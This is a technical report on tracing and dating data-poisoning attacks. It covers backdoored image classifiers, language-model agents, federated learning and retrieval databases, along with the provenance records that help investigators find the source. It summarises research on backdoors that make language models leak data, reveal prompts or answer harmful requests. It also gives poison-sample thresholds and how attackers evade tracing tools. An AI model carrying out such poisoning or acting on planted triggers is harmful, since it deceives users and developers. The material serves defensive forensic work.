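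A backdoor's strength does not reliably show whether it was inherited. The backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' base models still worked more than 90% of the time after clean training. The amount of clean training may explain part of the difference between the two teams' results, though neither team tested this. Boisvert and colleagues' largest clean set for τ-Bench had 5,000 examples, used twice in batches of 32, or only about 310 updates. Zhan and colleagues also showed that a supplier can prepare a backdoor to last, and their prepared version still worked 74% of the time on the seven-billion-parameter model. The measured strength also depends on where the trigger appears in the test. The unprepared backdoor in that model worked 20% of the time when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task, but 2% when it appeared at the earliest possible point.

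Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets a reward for succeeding, had little effect on the attacks in either study. In Boisvert and colleagues' study, agents improved at their tasks by about ten percentage points but leaked data as often as before. The reward depended only on completing the task, which an agent can do while leaking data. In one test by Zhan and colleagues, attack success rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test cases this could easily be chance.

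For an idealised model, it is possible to calculate how long the wear takes. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved that clean fine-tuning brings a poisoned model within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a clean one after

$$T = \frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\varepsilon\left(\alpha\,\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_b\right)}$$

updates. Here $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the original data, and $\gamma_p$, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ describe how sharply the losses on poisoned and clean data curve. An investigator who knew these numbers could work backwards from the remaining strength to the age. But the proof assumes strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and neural networks don't have them.

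Their experiments with small image classifiers show how badly the calculation can fail. They trained each classifier on half of a dataset, then fine-tuned it 15 times on new images that drifted a little each time, for example by rotating handwritten digits another four degrees. They poisoned 10% of either the initial data or the first update, and counted for how many later updates the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50%. Both backdoors faded, but the one from the initial data usually lasted longer, so an older backdoor can be stronger than a newer one. Adding more poison made the backdoor last longer up to a point, after which it made the backdoor fade sooner. Raising and then lowering the step size within each update usually erased the backdoor in one update. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) also reports that ordinary backdoors fade as an image model learns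 new tasks, and that attackers can slow this by using parts of the model that change little.

Backdoors in language models don't fade at a fixed rate either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, using several mixtures of poisoned and clean text. All the backdoors worked almost perfectly at first, then weakened at different rates under clean training. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

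The same experiments suggest that how precisely a backdoor responds to its trigger may reveal more about its age than how strongly it responds. The researchers also tested phrases similar to the trigger. Just after poisoning, these sometimes made the model switch to German too. Clean training soon corrected that, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. A backdoor that also responds to inputs that only resemble its trigger may therefore be recent. For the road-sign classifier, the equivalent test would be an orange sticker instead of a yellow one. Nobody has tried to date a backdoor this way, and the evidence comes from one family of models.

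### Pretraining or fine-tuning

With language models, an investigator may only need to know which stage of training introduced the poison. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with up to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then trained them to be helpful and harmless chatbots. Three of the four planted behaviours survived: writing gibberish after a trigger, revealing the prompt after a trigger, and favouring one answer in certain comparisons, such as claiming California is larger than Texas. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

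The fourth behaviour, answering harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive, probably because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but does nothing to discourage gibberish after an odd phrase. Souly and colleagues did implant this behaviour by poisoning fine-tuning data. So if a finished chatbot answers harmful requests after a trigger, the poison more likely entered after pretraining. This is weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues suspect their models were too limited to learn the behaviour properly, and a better-trained model might have kept it. The poisoning still had some effect, since the trigger often made the models produce incoherent text.

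### The number of poisoned samples

A channel that supplied very little data can still be the source of a backdoor. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

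The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set contained 1,000 or 100,000 samples. An investigator therefore can't rule out a vendor just because it supplied only a thousandth of the data.

A backdoor can appear abruptly as the number of poisoned samples grows. Boisvert and colleagues looked for the smallest number of directly poisoned traces that would work in τ-Bench. The attack success rate was 0% with 40 traces, 1.02% with 80, and 97.13% with 100. In their web experiments, which used a much larger dataset, the attack had no effect with fewer than 225 poisoned examples.

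The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on how the developer trains. With 1,000 fine-tuning samples, Souly and colleagues needed 90 poisoned ones at the lowest step size they tried and 20 at the highest. The position of the poison in the training order matters too, but their report is inconsistent about how. They write in an appendix that 20 poisoned samples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, while in a caption they write that poison at the start was mostly ineffective.

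### Dating a backdoor by replay

Since neither the strength of a backdoor nor its behaviour gives a reliable date, an investigator can look at earlier models instead. The method, replay, finds the earliest model that has the backdoor:

1. Take the trigger from the failure event and prepare a test set, with the same inputs once with the trigger and once without.
2. Run the test set on every model the developer has kept, in order of date.
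3. If a model is missing, retrain it on the version of the dataset from that date, with the original settings.
4. Find the earliest model that fails on the triggered inputs. The change that completed the backdoor came between that model and the one before it.

For the road-sign developer, who kept three models, the work amounts to running a few hundred photographs of stop signs, with and without yellow stickers, through each of them. The expected results, if 300 poisoned images are enough for the backdoor, are these:

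| Account | January model | April model | July model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor |
| Vehicle | Clean | Clean | Backdoor |
| Re-delivery | Clean | Clean | Backdoor |
| Split, if 180 images are enough | Backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor |
| Split, if 180 images are too few | Clean | Clean | Backdoor |

The test can distinguish the purchase account from the vehicle and re-delivery accounts, but not those two from each other, because the poison entered the training set in July under both. The split account can produce the same result as any of the others. To tell the vehicle and re-delivery accounts apart, the developer could train a model on the July dataset without the cars' uploads. The backdoor would persist if the vendor's replacement files carried the poison and disappear if the cars' uploads did. This only works if the developer knows each file's source.

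Testing an existing model is cheap, so an investigator should test all of them. Retraining is expensive, and a binary search reduces the number of runs. The investigator retrains on the middle version, discards the half of the history that the result rules out, and repeats. If there are $m$ versions and the last one is known to produce the backdoor, the search takes at most

$$\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$$

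runs. For a year of weekly versions, that is 6 runs instead of up to 51. Boisvert and colleagues give the time for one fine-tuning run on eight GPUs as 5 to 6 hours for τ-Bench and 15 to 20 hours for WebArena. At those speeds, the search would take 30 to 36 hours for a τ-Bench agent and four to five days for a WebArena agent. Retraining on every version would take about 11 to 13 days and 32 to 43 days.

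These figures assume one run per version, which may not be enough. Souly and colleagues ran additional repeats when a fine-tuning set contained 30 to 60 poisoned samples, because results varied more in that range. Close to the threshold, the same data can produce a working backdoor in one run and a much weaker one in another. Three runs per version would triple the cost.

Pretraining a large model again is usually impractical, but Souly and colleagues avoided full pretraining in several experiments by resuming from published checkpoints of Pythia, an open family of models. If a developer kept checkpoints, an investigator could do the same and repeat only the training after the last clean one. Checkpoints are less useful for dating the poisoning when the developer has shuffled the data, because text from every channel and month is spread over the whole run. The step at which the backdoor appears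 then mainly reflects how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

Binary search also requires that a backdoor, once present, stays. This is plausible if the developer retrains on all the data each time, since the old poison is still there. If the developer only fine-tunes the previous model on new data, the backdoor can fade and come back. Suppose models 3 to 6 of 16 have the backdoor, and new poison brings it back in model 12. The search would test model 8, find it clean, rule out the earlier models and end up at model 12. The earlier poisoning and its source would go unnoticed.

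### When the first appearance misleads

Even a correct search finds only when the backdoor began to work. Suppose a τ-Bench developer trains an agent on data containing 80 poisoned traces, later adds a batch with 20 more, and retrains on everything. Going by the thresholds above, attack success would jump from about 1% to about 97%. Replay would date the backdoor to the later batch, which supplied only a fifth of the poisoned traces. Deleting that batch would nearly eliminate the backdoor and so appear to confirm the finding, but the other 80 traces would remain in the data, and adding another 20 could restore the backdoor.

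This is an inference from the data, because Boisvert and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of poisoned traces and never delivered the poison in two batches. It should hold best when the developer retrains from the same starting point each time, as in their experiments. The result is harder to predict when the developer fine-tunes the previous model on the new batch alone.

This risk applies to the split account of the road-sign case. If 180 images are too few to create a backdoor, the January and April models will pass the test and the investigator will blame the July uploads, even though the vendor supplied 60% of the poison. Before concluding that the January data is clean, the investigator should search it for images like those found in July.

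Larger tests can sometimes reveal an incomplete backdoor. With a success rate of 1.02%, the chance of at least one leak in $n$ triggered tests is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0102)^n$$

which is 64% for 100 tests and 95% for 300. One leak to the attacker's server would be significant, because a clean agent has no reason to contact it. With road signs, one error in a hundred could be an ordinary mistake. With 40 poisoned traces the success rate was 0%, so further tests of this kind would probably find nothing.

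Measuring how close the model comes to failing may help date the poisoning. Zhan and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by the cross-entropy loss on the attacker's chosen action, averaged over inputs with the trigger. This loss can fall long before the model takes the action. If the January classifier gave "speed limit" a probability of 5% on stickered stop signs and 0.1% on plain ones, that would suggest some poison was already there in January, even though the classifier still read every sign correctly. Zhan and colleagues used this loss to study how backdoors survive training, so its value for dating is untested.

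A backdoor can also first appear when no new poison has arrived. In experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, the same 5% of poisoned traces gave 47% attack success on the smaller model and 99.7% on the larger one, so a developer who moved to a larger model could end up with a working backdoor from old data. Raising the step size could have the same effect. If the developer changed the model or the settings between the last clean version and the first bad one, the investigator should retrain the new configuration on the older data before blaming the new data.

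### Poison that stays hidden until a deletion

Deleting data can also make the effect of poisoning appear for the first time. Many organisations let people withdraw their data, and *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes the cautious way to do it. The organisation erases the raw data and also removes its influence from the trained model, which is known as machine unlearning. In principle, an attacker could submit poisoned samples together with others that cancel their effect. The model would pass its tests until the developer unlearned the cancelling samples at the attacker's request.

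Planted data can also do harm when its owner asks for its removal. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack in which the planted samples make quick, approximate removal so inaccurate that the developer has to retrain the model in full. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) reports that even requests to delete images that were never in the training set can ruin an image classifier's accuracy, and that most checks on such requests either miss these attacks or reject too many honest requests.

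Replay would date a hidden backdoor to the deletion, although the developer added nothing then and the poison could have been in the data since the beginning. An investigator who looks only at newly arrived samples would find no suspects, so the dataset's history has to include deletions. Even then, a developer who has honoured the deletion request no longer holds the deleted samples, so nobody can put them back and retrain to see whether the backdoor disappears.

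## Experiments that trace poison to a contributor or a live source

Some developers never hold the training samples, because contributors keep their data to themselves. An investigator then can't look for poisoned samples, but may still be able to find out which contributor sent the poison.

### Clients that keep their data

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with many clients, such as phones, hospitals or cars. In each round, a central server sends the clients the current model, with parameters $w_t$. Client $i$ trains it on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the parameters, its update $g_t^{(i)}$. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the model.

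In federated learning, a malicious client can train on images with a trigger and a false label, then send the server its model update like any other client. The server never sees the images, so it can't use tools that search the training set. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes FLForensics, which identifies malicious clients instead of poisoned samples.

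During training, the server saves the model and every participating client's update at regular intervals, by default every tenth round. After a failure event with input $x$ and wrong label $y$, it gives each client a score:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}$$

The sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model is confident in the wrong label. Each term estimates how much the client's update, on its own, would have lowered that loss, so a high score means the client's updates pushed the model towards the mistake.

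Honest clients can also score highly. A car that drives mostly on motorways may have photographed hundreds of speed limit signs, and its updates make the model more likely to predict "speed limit" for any image. The server therefore computes another score, $s_i'$, for an image of random noise with the same label $y$. The motorway car scores highly on both, while a malicious client scores highly only on the failure event, because it trained the model to respond to a trigger that the noise lacks.

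FLForensics clusters the clients by their two scores and drops every cluster whose average $s_i$ is not positive. For each remaining cluster, it divides the average $s_i'$ by the average $s_i$, and it flags the cluster if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining clients together.

That combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it. If any group remains, FLForensics will therefore flag at least one as malicious, even when the failure was an ordinary error. Jia and colleagues suggest that if every remaining group's ratio lies between 0.2 and 5, the input was probably not part of an attack. This check was right for 96% of 50 attacked inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors.

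Jia and colleagues also prove that malicious clients score at least as high on $s_i$ as honest clients with few examples of the target label, and that their gap $s_i' - s_i$ is no larger than any honest client's. The proof has several conditions:

- Every client takes part in every saved round.
- The comparison input is a real example of the target label.
- The loss changes linearly near the current parameters.
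- In each saved round, a malicious update leaves the loss on the attacked input no higher than an honest update would, and the loss on the comparison input no lower.

The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold in practice, and their main experiments use random noise as the comparison input. The theorem also ranks clients without guaranteeing a gap wide enough for the clustering to separate them.

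The researchers tested FLForensics against three attacks on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, usually with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. It made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and dataset. In the worst combination, which had 40 clients, it wrongly flagged one of the 32 honest clients and missed one of the eight malicious ones. When it used only $s_i$ on CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged 9 or 10 of the 80 honest clients.

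Malicious clients can try to hide by attacking less often. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| When malicious clients attack | Attack success | Honest clients accused | Malicious clients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 68% | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Each round with 50% probability | 55% | 1 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Each round with 20% probability | 20% | 1 of 80 | 7 of 20 |
| Every tenth round | 12% | 10 of 80 | 0 of 20 |

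Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers can evade the tool only by weakening their attack. That is roughly right, but a backdoor that works 55% of the time is still dangerous, and the tool missed two of that backdoor's twenty sources.

Each term in a client's score comes from a dated training round, so the saved updates might also show when that client's updates began to favour the mistake. Jia and colleagues summed the terms and did not test this. Even if it worked, the round would show when the training happened, not when the data was captured.

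### Data owners whose data nobody may see

Hospitals and banks sometimes want to train a shared model without revealing their records. With secure multi-party computation, each owner splits its data into random-looking pieces and gives one piece to each of several servers, which train the model together without being able to read the data. An owner can still submit poisoned records, and nobody can inspect them.

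Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, present a tool that ranks the owners by their responsibility for a failure event. It builds on GAS, Hammoudeh and Lowd's score for single samples. If $S_i$ is the set of scores for owner $i$'s samples, the owner's score is the average of the $k$ highest:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{top-}k(S_i)_j$$

Averaging over all of an owner's samples would hide the poison if it made up, say, 0.1% of them. On CIFAR-10, $k = 32$ worked well for several attacks. The service reveals only owner-level scores, because scores for individual samples could help someone work out whether a particular record was in the data.

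To trace a failure later, the servers need each sample's gradient at several points in training. UTrace keeps only the gradients of the last layer or two and shrinks them further by multiplying them by a random matrix $G$. For any two gradients $u$ and $v$, this preserves the inner product on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Gu)^{\top}(Gv)\right] = u^{\top}v$$

Tracing therefore still works after the owners have left or deleted their records.

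Camel, an earlier tool for the same setting, unlearns each owner's data in turn and checks whether the mistake disappears. This can fail when several owners hold poison, because the other owners' poison can keep the mistake in place. Removing one batch can be uninformative for the same reason in the road-sign case, if the poison was split across batches. UTrace compares gradients, so one owner's score doesn't depend on whether another owner submitted the same poison.

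Rose and colleagues tested both approaches on CIFAR-10 with ten owners. They set the accusation threshold to target a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so that ordinary errors would rarely lead to an accusation. The table gives the share of malicious owners that each approach identified.

| Attack | UTrace, 1 malicious owner | UTrace, 4 malicious owners | Unlearning, 1 malicious owner | Unlearning, 4 malicious owners |
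|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| *BadNets* with random label noise | 99% | 95% | 22% | 0% |
| Subpopulation (dirty-label) | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Witches' Brew (clean-label) | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label backdoor) | 35% | 0% | 79% | 9% |

Rose and colleagues designed the label-noise attack to defeat unlearning, so that row favours their tool, UTrace. On ordinary *BadNets*, unlearning found slightly more malicious owners but wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of honest ones, compared with at most 0.02% for UTrace. Neither approach is reliable on clean-label attacks.

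The ranking can still help when the threshold fails. In the Witches' Brew tests, the owner UTrace ranked highest was malicious every time, even when four of the ten owners were malicious and the threshold led to no accusations. Probably none of the four stood out enough from the rest. An investigator could use the ranking to decide whom to ask first, without accusing anyone based on it.

Comparing contributors by their highest scores is biased against those with many more samples. In the road-sign case, the 32 highest scores among the vendor's 500,000 clean purchased images will tend to be higher than the 32 highest among 40,000 clean uploads, because there are more purchased images.

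### Ratings from ordinary users

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user with no special access could plant false beliefs in a chatbot retrained on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The user can't write the model's answers, so the attack gets the model to produce the false one. The user asks the chatbot to flip a coin and reply with a true statement on heads and a false one on tails, then approves the false replies and rejects the true ones. The coin flip matters because the user would have nothing to approve if the model never gave the false answer, and approval would teach the model little if it always did.

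The researchers retrained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned to promote the false claim that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack and 51% after it, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. Its score on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed.

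The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial headlines 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison.

The effect was weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 2,000 poisoned ratings, it went back to its old answers about invented animals and financial news. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. After 200 poisoned ratings, the model switched off a security check in 60% of programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new claim.

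These results come from KTO, which learns from ratings of individual answers. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice tests. The researchers call this comparable, but it is far below the 51% with KTO. They also assembled the poisoned ratings themselves instead of collecting them from a live service, whose safeguards might have caught the attack.

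The researchers did not try to trace the ratings back to the user. Doing so would depend on what data the company had kept. If it stored only the answers and their ratings, each poisoned record would look like someone approving the chatbot's own words. If it also stored the prompts and account numbers, an investigator might find 200 requests for a coin flip from one account. A record of which model version wrote each answer would help date the poison, because a rated answer can't be older than the model that produced it. For a deployed chatbot, that could show that the poison came from people using it.

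### False text in a searched document

A wrong answer can also come from text that the model never trained on. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever searches a database for the texts most similar to the user's question and gives them to the language model to use in its answer. An attacker can place a false text in the database, or in a public source, such as Wikipedia, that the developer uses to fill it. Researchers also call this poisoning, although it does not change the training data or the model's parameters. Searching the training set would therefore not find the false text.

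Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics to find such texts. It starts from a user's question and the wrong answer that the user reported:

1. Retrieve the five texts most similar to the question.
2. Ask a language model, for each one, whether the text tries to induce the wrong answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
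3. Remove the texts that get a yes and retrieve again, until five texts have passed.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three question-answering datasets with three attacks, each placing five false texts per question. It missed at most 3.2% of the false texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. These rates cover only the few texts it examined for each report, so 2.7% means about one wrongly flagged text per seven reports. Like CodeTracer, RAGForensics can also flag texts with honest mistakes that match the bad output.

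Much the same team later built RAGOrigin. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) argues that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between a false text and the wrong answer. RAGOrigin sorts the database by similarity to the question and gives the texts to the model in groups of five. It stops when the share of groups that reproduced the wrong answer falls to half. If the first two groups reproduce it and the next two don't, the search stops at 20 texts. This can catch false texts that ranked just below the top five and would move up once someone deleted the others.

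RAGOrigin then averages three standardised scores for each of these texts: its similarity to the question, how well a separate model can predict the question from the text, and how likely that model is to give the wrong answer when given the text. It clusters the texts into two groups and flags the group with the higher average. In tests with 15 attacks and databases of up to 16.7 million texts, it outperformed the older tool. But one group always scores higher, so RAGOrigin will flag something even if the database is clean, and an investigator first has to establish that the fault lies in retrieval.

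### Telling a retrieval fault from a training fault

The basic test is to ask the same model the same question without the retrieved text. If the wrong answer disappears, the text probably caused it. If it remains, the model either learned it in training or never learned the right one. But removing all the text can create a new error, because the model may need some of it to answer correctly. RAGForensics therefore removes only the texts it has flagged, has the retriever replace them, and asks again. If the model gives the original wrong answer again, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack on the database did not cause it.

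This test can be misleading if the model has a backdoor. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was sometimes a notice in a customer record that the agent read while working. Removing the record would stop the failure, but the backdoor would remain in the model. The investigator should therefore also give the suspect text to a model without the backdoor, such as an earlier version that passed the trigger test.

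| Suspect model without the text | Clean model with the text | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Still fails | Either result | The model's training, though the text may be false as well |
| Answers correctly | Fails too | The retrieved text |
| Answers correctly | Answers correctly | A backdoor in the suspect model, with its trigger in the text |

The last row is only suggestive, because models differ in how easily a false text changes their answers. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so each cell needs several runs. The investigator also needs the texts that the model received when it failed, because searching the current database won't find a false text that an attacker has since deleted.

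### The log and its cost

These methods can identify a source only if the developer kept a log that ties each update, dataset, rating or document to its contributor. For FLForensics, this log is the largest burden. Its size grows with the size of the model, the number of saved rounds and the number of clients in each. Jia and colleagues needed between 3 and 22 GB for their small models. By the same calculation, a model with a billion parameters, 100 clients and 150 saved rounds would need about 60 TB. Saving fewer rounds reduces storage, and on CIFAR-10, 50 rounds worked as well as 150, but with 10 the tool misidentified three honest clients as malicious.

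UTrace's compressed gradients save space but take computing time. Preparing them for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours when the servers could be trusted to follow the protocol and 1,372 hours when they couldn't. Camel took 696 and 2,734 hours in the same two cases. Tracing one failure then took UTrace less than four minutes on a local network, but up to about six hours over a simulated long-distance connection.

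A retrieval log takes fewer resources to keep. If each text takes 2 KB, copying the five texts behind every answer adds 10 KB per answer, or 10 GB for a million answers. It takes much less space to store each version of a text once, with its source and the date it entered the database, and log only the version numbers with each answer.

The privacy risk is harder to reduce. People join federated learning partly to keep their data to themselves, but their updates can reveal something about it. Jia and colleagues note that saving updates adds no risk if an intruder was already in the server before training, since the intruder could have copied them anyway, but it does add risk if the intruder arrives later. Some federated systems avoid this by encrypting updates so that the server sees only their total, but FLForensics then has no individual updates to score. Logs of prompts and ratings are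 also sensitive, because users type private information into chatbots.

A developer can replace contributors' names with random codes and keep the key separately, so that an investigator looks up only the contributors that a trace has flagged. The code still identifies a device or an account rather than a person. Jia and colleagues assume that an attacker may use fake clients or hacked genuine ones, and if the client was hacked, the log leads to another victim.

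## How lineage records and dataset versions date a sample

The road-sign developer now has 300 flagged images and, if its logs are complete and correct, a record of which vendor or car sent each file. Each record describes the file as it arrived. Under the re-delivery account, the vendor replaced its January files in July with new ones of the same names, so a record written in January has the right vendor but the wrong month for the poison. To date the poison, the developer needs to know whether each file has changed since it arrived and which files each model trained on.

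### Hashes, manifests and commits

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different result. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Among $n$ files, the chance of an accidental match is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2^{257}}$$

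which for 600,000 images is roughly $10^{-66}$. If two hashes agree, the developer can treat the files as identical.

A hash carries no date. To get one, the developer writes a manifest for each dataset version, which lists every sample with its hash. An image whose hash is in the July manifest and missing from the April one entered the dataset between the two. If $M_v$ is the set of hashes in version $v$, the first version that contains a hash $h$ is

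$$\text{first}(h) = \min\{v : h \in M_v\}$$

Dataset manifests can date a sample's entry only to the interval between two versions. With three versions a year, an image might be dated to between April and July, and finding the exact day requires an ingestion log.

The hash should cover the label as well as the image. If the labels are in a separate, unhashed spreadsheet, someone can relabel 300 stop signs as speed limit signs without changing the manifest.

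Manifests are files too, and someone could edit an old one. Version-control systems guard against this with commits. Each commit records the manifest's hash, the date $t_v$, the person responsible $a_v$, and the hash of the commit before it:

$$c_v = H\left(H(M_v)\,\Vert\, c_{v-1}\,\Vert\, t_v\,\Vert\, a_v\right)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ means joining the pieces end to end. Changing one line of the January manifest changes the January commit's hash, which in turn changes the April and July hashes. Anyone who recorded the July hash at the time can therefore detect the edit. If nobody outside the company has a copy, the developer can rewrite all three commits and leave no trace, a gap that signatures and public logs are meant to close. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) summarises its manifest with a Merkle tree, in which each entry is the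 hash of two entries below it. With 600,000 images, about 20 hashes would be enough to prove that a given image belongs to the version.

A manifest shows that a file changed but not what it looked like before. For that the developer needs append-only storage, which saves each new file beside the old one instead of overwriting it. The price is low when few files change: 300 replaced images of 200 KB each take up 60 MB. The store also keeps a table with the file's name, its hash, and the times from which and until which the name pointed to that hash. To see the dataset as it was at time $t$, the developer selects the rows with

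$$t_{\text{from}} \le t < t_{\text{until}}$$

If the poisoned pictures came in a re-delivery, a query for 1 May returns the vendor's clean pictures and a query for 1 August returns the poisoned ones. The same queries recover the exact training data that Shan and colleagues' tool needs.

lakeFS is a real system of this kind. It adds versions, in the style of the programmers' tool Git, to ordinary file storage, and a training job can refer to a particular version. But as Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, point out, it fits into a company's own pipelines and doesn't help outsiders who receive the data to verify its history. If the vendor used lakeFS, the developer would still see only what the vendor delivered.

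### Entities, activities and agents

Dataset versions show which files a dataset contained, but not how they got there. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of language-model data, distinguishes two things an investigator wants to know: a data item's provenance, or where it came from, and its lineage, or how it changed over its whole life.

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides the common vocabulary for recording lineage and dataset versions. It has three kinds of object. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an image file. An activity, such as a labelling job or a training run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. In one of the standard's examples, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two different entities, with the drive as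 the activity between them. A vendor's January file and its July replacement are likewise two entities, even if they share a name.

Under the re-delivery account, the history of one poisoned image could look like this in PROV's notation, with invented dates:

```
entity(ex:sign417_july, [ex:hash="9c41..."])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:sign417_july, ex:second_delivery, 2026-07-03T11:05:00)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:second_delivery, ex:vendor)
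wasDerivedFrom(ex:sign417_july, ex:sign417_january)
hadMember(ex:dataset_july, ex:sign417_july)
used(ex:training_july, ex:dataset_july, 2026-07-10T08:00:00)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:model_july, ex:training_july, 2026-07-12T17:30:00)
```

The second line gives the ingestion time, because the delivery produced the copy in the developer's store. The sixth gives the training time. A further line for the original photograph would give the capture time. PROV has a place for all three dates but makes each one optional. A valid "wasGeneratedBy" statement needs only one of its four extra parts, which might be the name of the activity rather than the time. A developer can therefore keep records that comply with the standard and still be unable to date any image.

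Under the standard, an activity may use one entity and produce another without the second deriving from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The statements above show that the July run used the dataset containing the altered image and produced the July model, but they don't show whether that image contributed to the backdoor. The traceback experiments address that question.

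PROV also lets a group of statements, called a bundle, have its own provenance, so a reader can find out who wrote them and when. This helps an investigator, because a lineage record that someone wrote in August, after the car misread the sign, deserves less trust than one that a program wrote in July.

### Linking datasets to training runs

Developers seldom write PROV statements by hand. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents yProv4ML, a library that writes them during training. The programmer's script logs files, settings and measurements, and the library records each one as something the run "used" or something that "wasGeneratedBy" the run. Anything the programmer doesn't mark as an input counts as an output. If the programmer logs the training set without marking it as an input, the record would show that the run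 produced the dataset, and a search for models trained on that dataset would miss the resulting model.

Padovani and colleagues report that moving the measurements into a compressed format cut one record from 39.8 MB to between 2 and 3 MB. They give no figure for how much the library slows training. They also observe that the steps that turn raw data into a training set are often improvised and then lost. Those steps matter most for finding the channel through which poisoned samples entered.

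Some other recent record-keeping also starts late. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 language models, with a manifest for each of five stages: two kinds of training, file conversion, deployment and evaluation. Each manifest is kept both in a central registry and next to the files it describes, so the history survives if the registry fails. None of the five stages covers how the data arrived.

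In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) list what a training record should contain: dataset identifiers, versions or hashes; the sampling policy; the run's start and end times; and hashes of what the run produced. The sampling policy matters because a run may use only part of a dataset version. If the developer trains on a random tenth of the July version, a given poisoned image in it has a 90% chance of never reaching the model, even though the record correctly links the run to that version. This is a position paper and doesn't include any measurements yet.

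The most detailed records link a sample to the individual training steps that used it. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, describes a language model released with its complete pretraining data, every intermediate checkpoint and the software to rerun any step. The OPEN-1B team fixed the order of the data and the order in which machines add numbers, since variation in the latter usually causes small differences between runs. One ordinary machine can therefore repeat any step and get exactly the same bits. An investigator who found a poisoned document in such a model's training data could look up the steps that used it and load the last checkpoint before the first of them.

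### Following one row through a pipeline

Between the store and the training run, programs filter, merge and convert the data. A row in the finished dataset then no longer has the same position as the row it came from, and perhaps not the same hash either. Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025), in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, record each step as a table of zeros and ones, which they call a binary tensor:

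$$T(o, i) = 1 \quad \text{if output row } o \text{ came from input row } i$$

For a step that only changes values, such as resizing images, the ones lie on the diagonal. A filter leaves an all-zero column for each row it removed. When a step appends one dataset to another, there is a separate table for each source, so finding the table that has a 1 for a given output row identifies the source. To trace a row through two steps, the program combines their tables:

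$$T(o, i) = \bigvee_m \left( T_2(o, m) \wedge T_1(m, i) \right)$$

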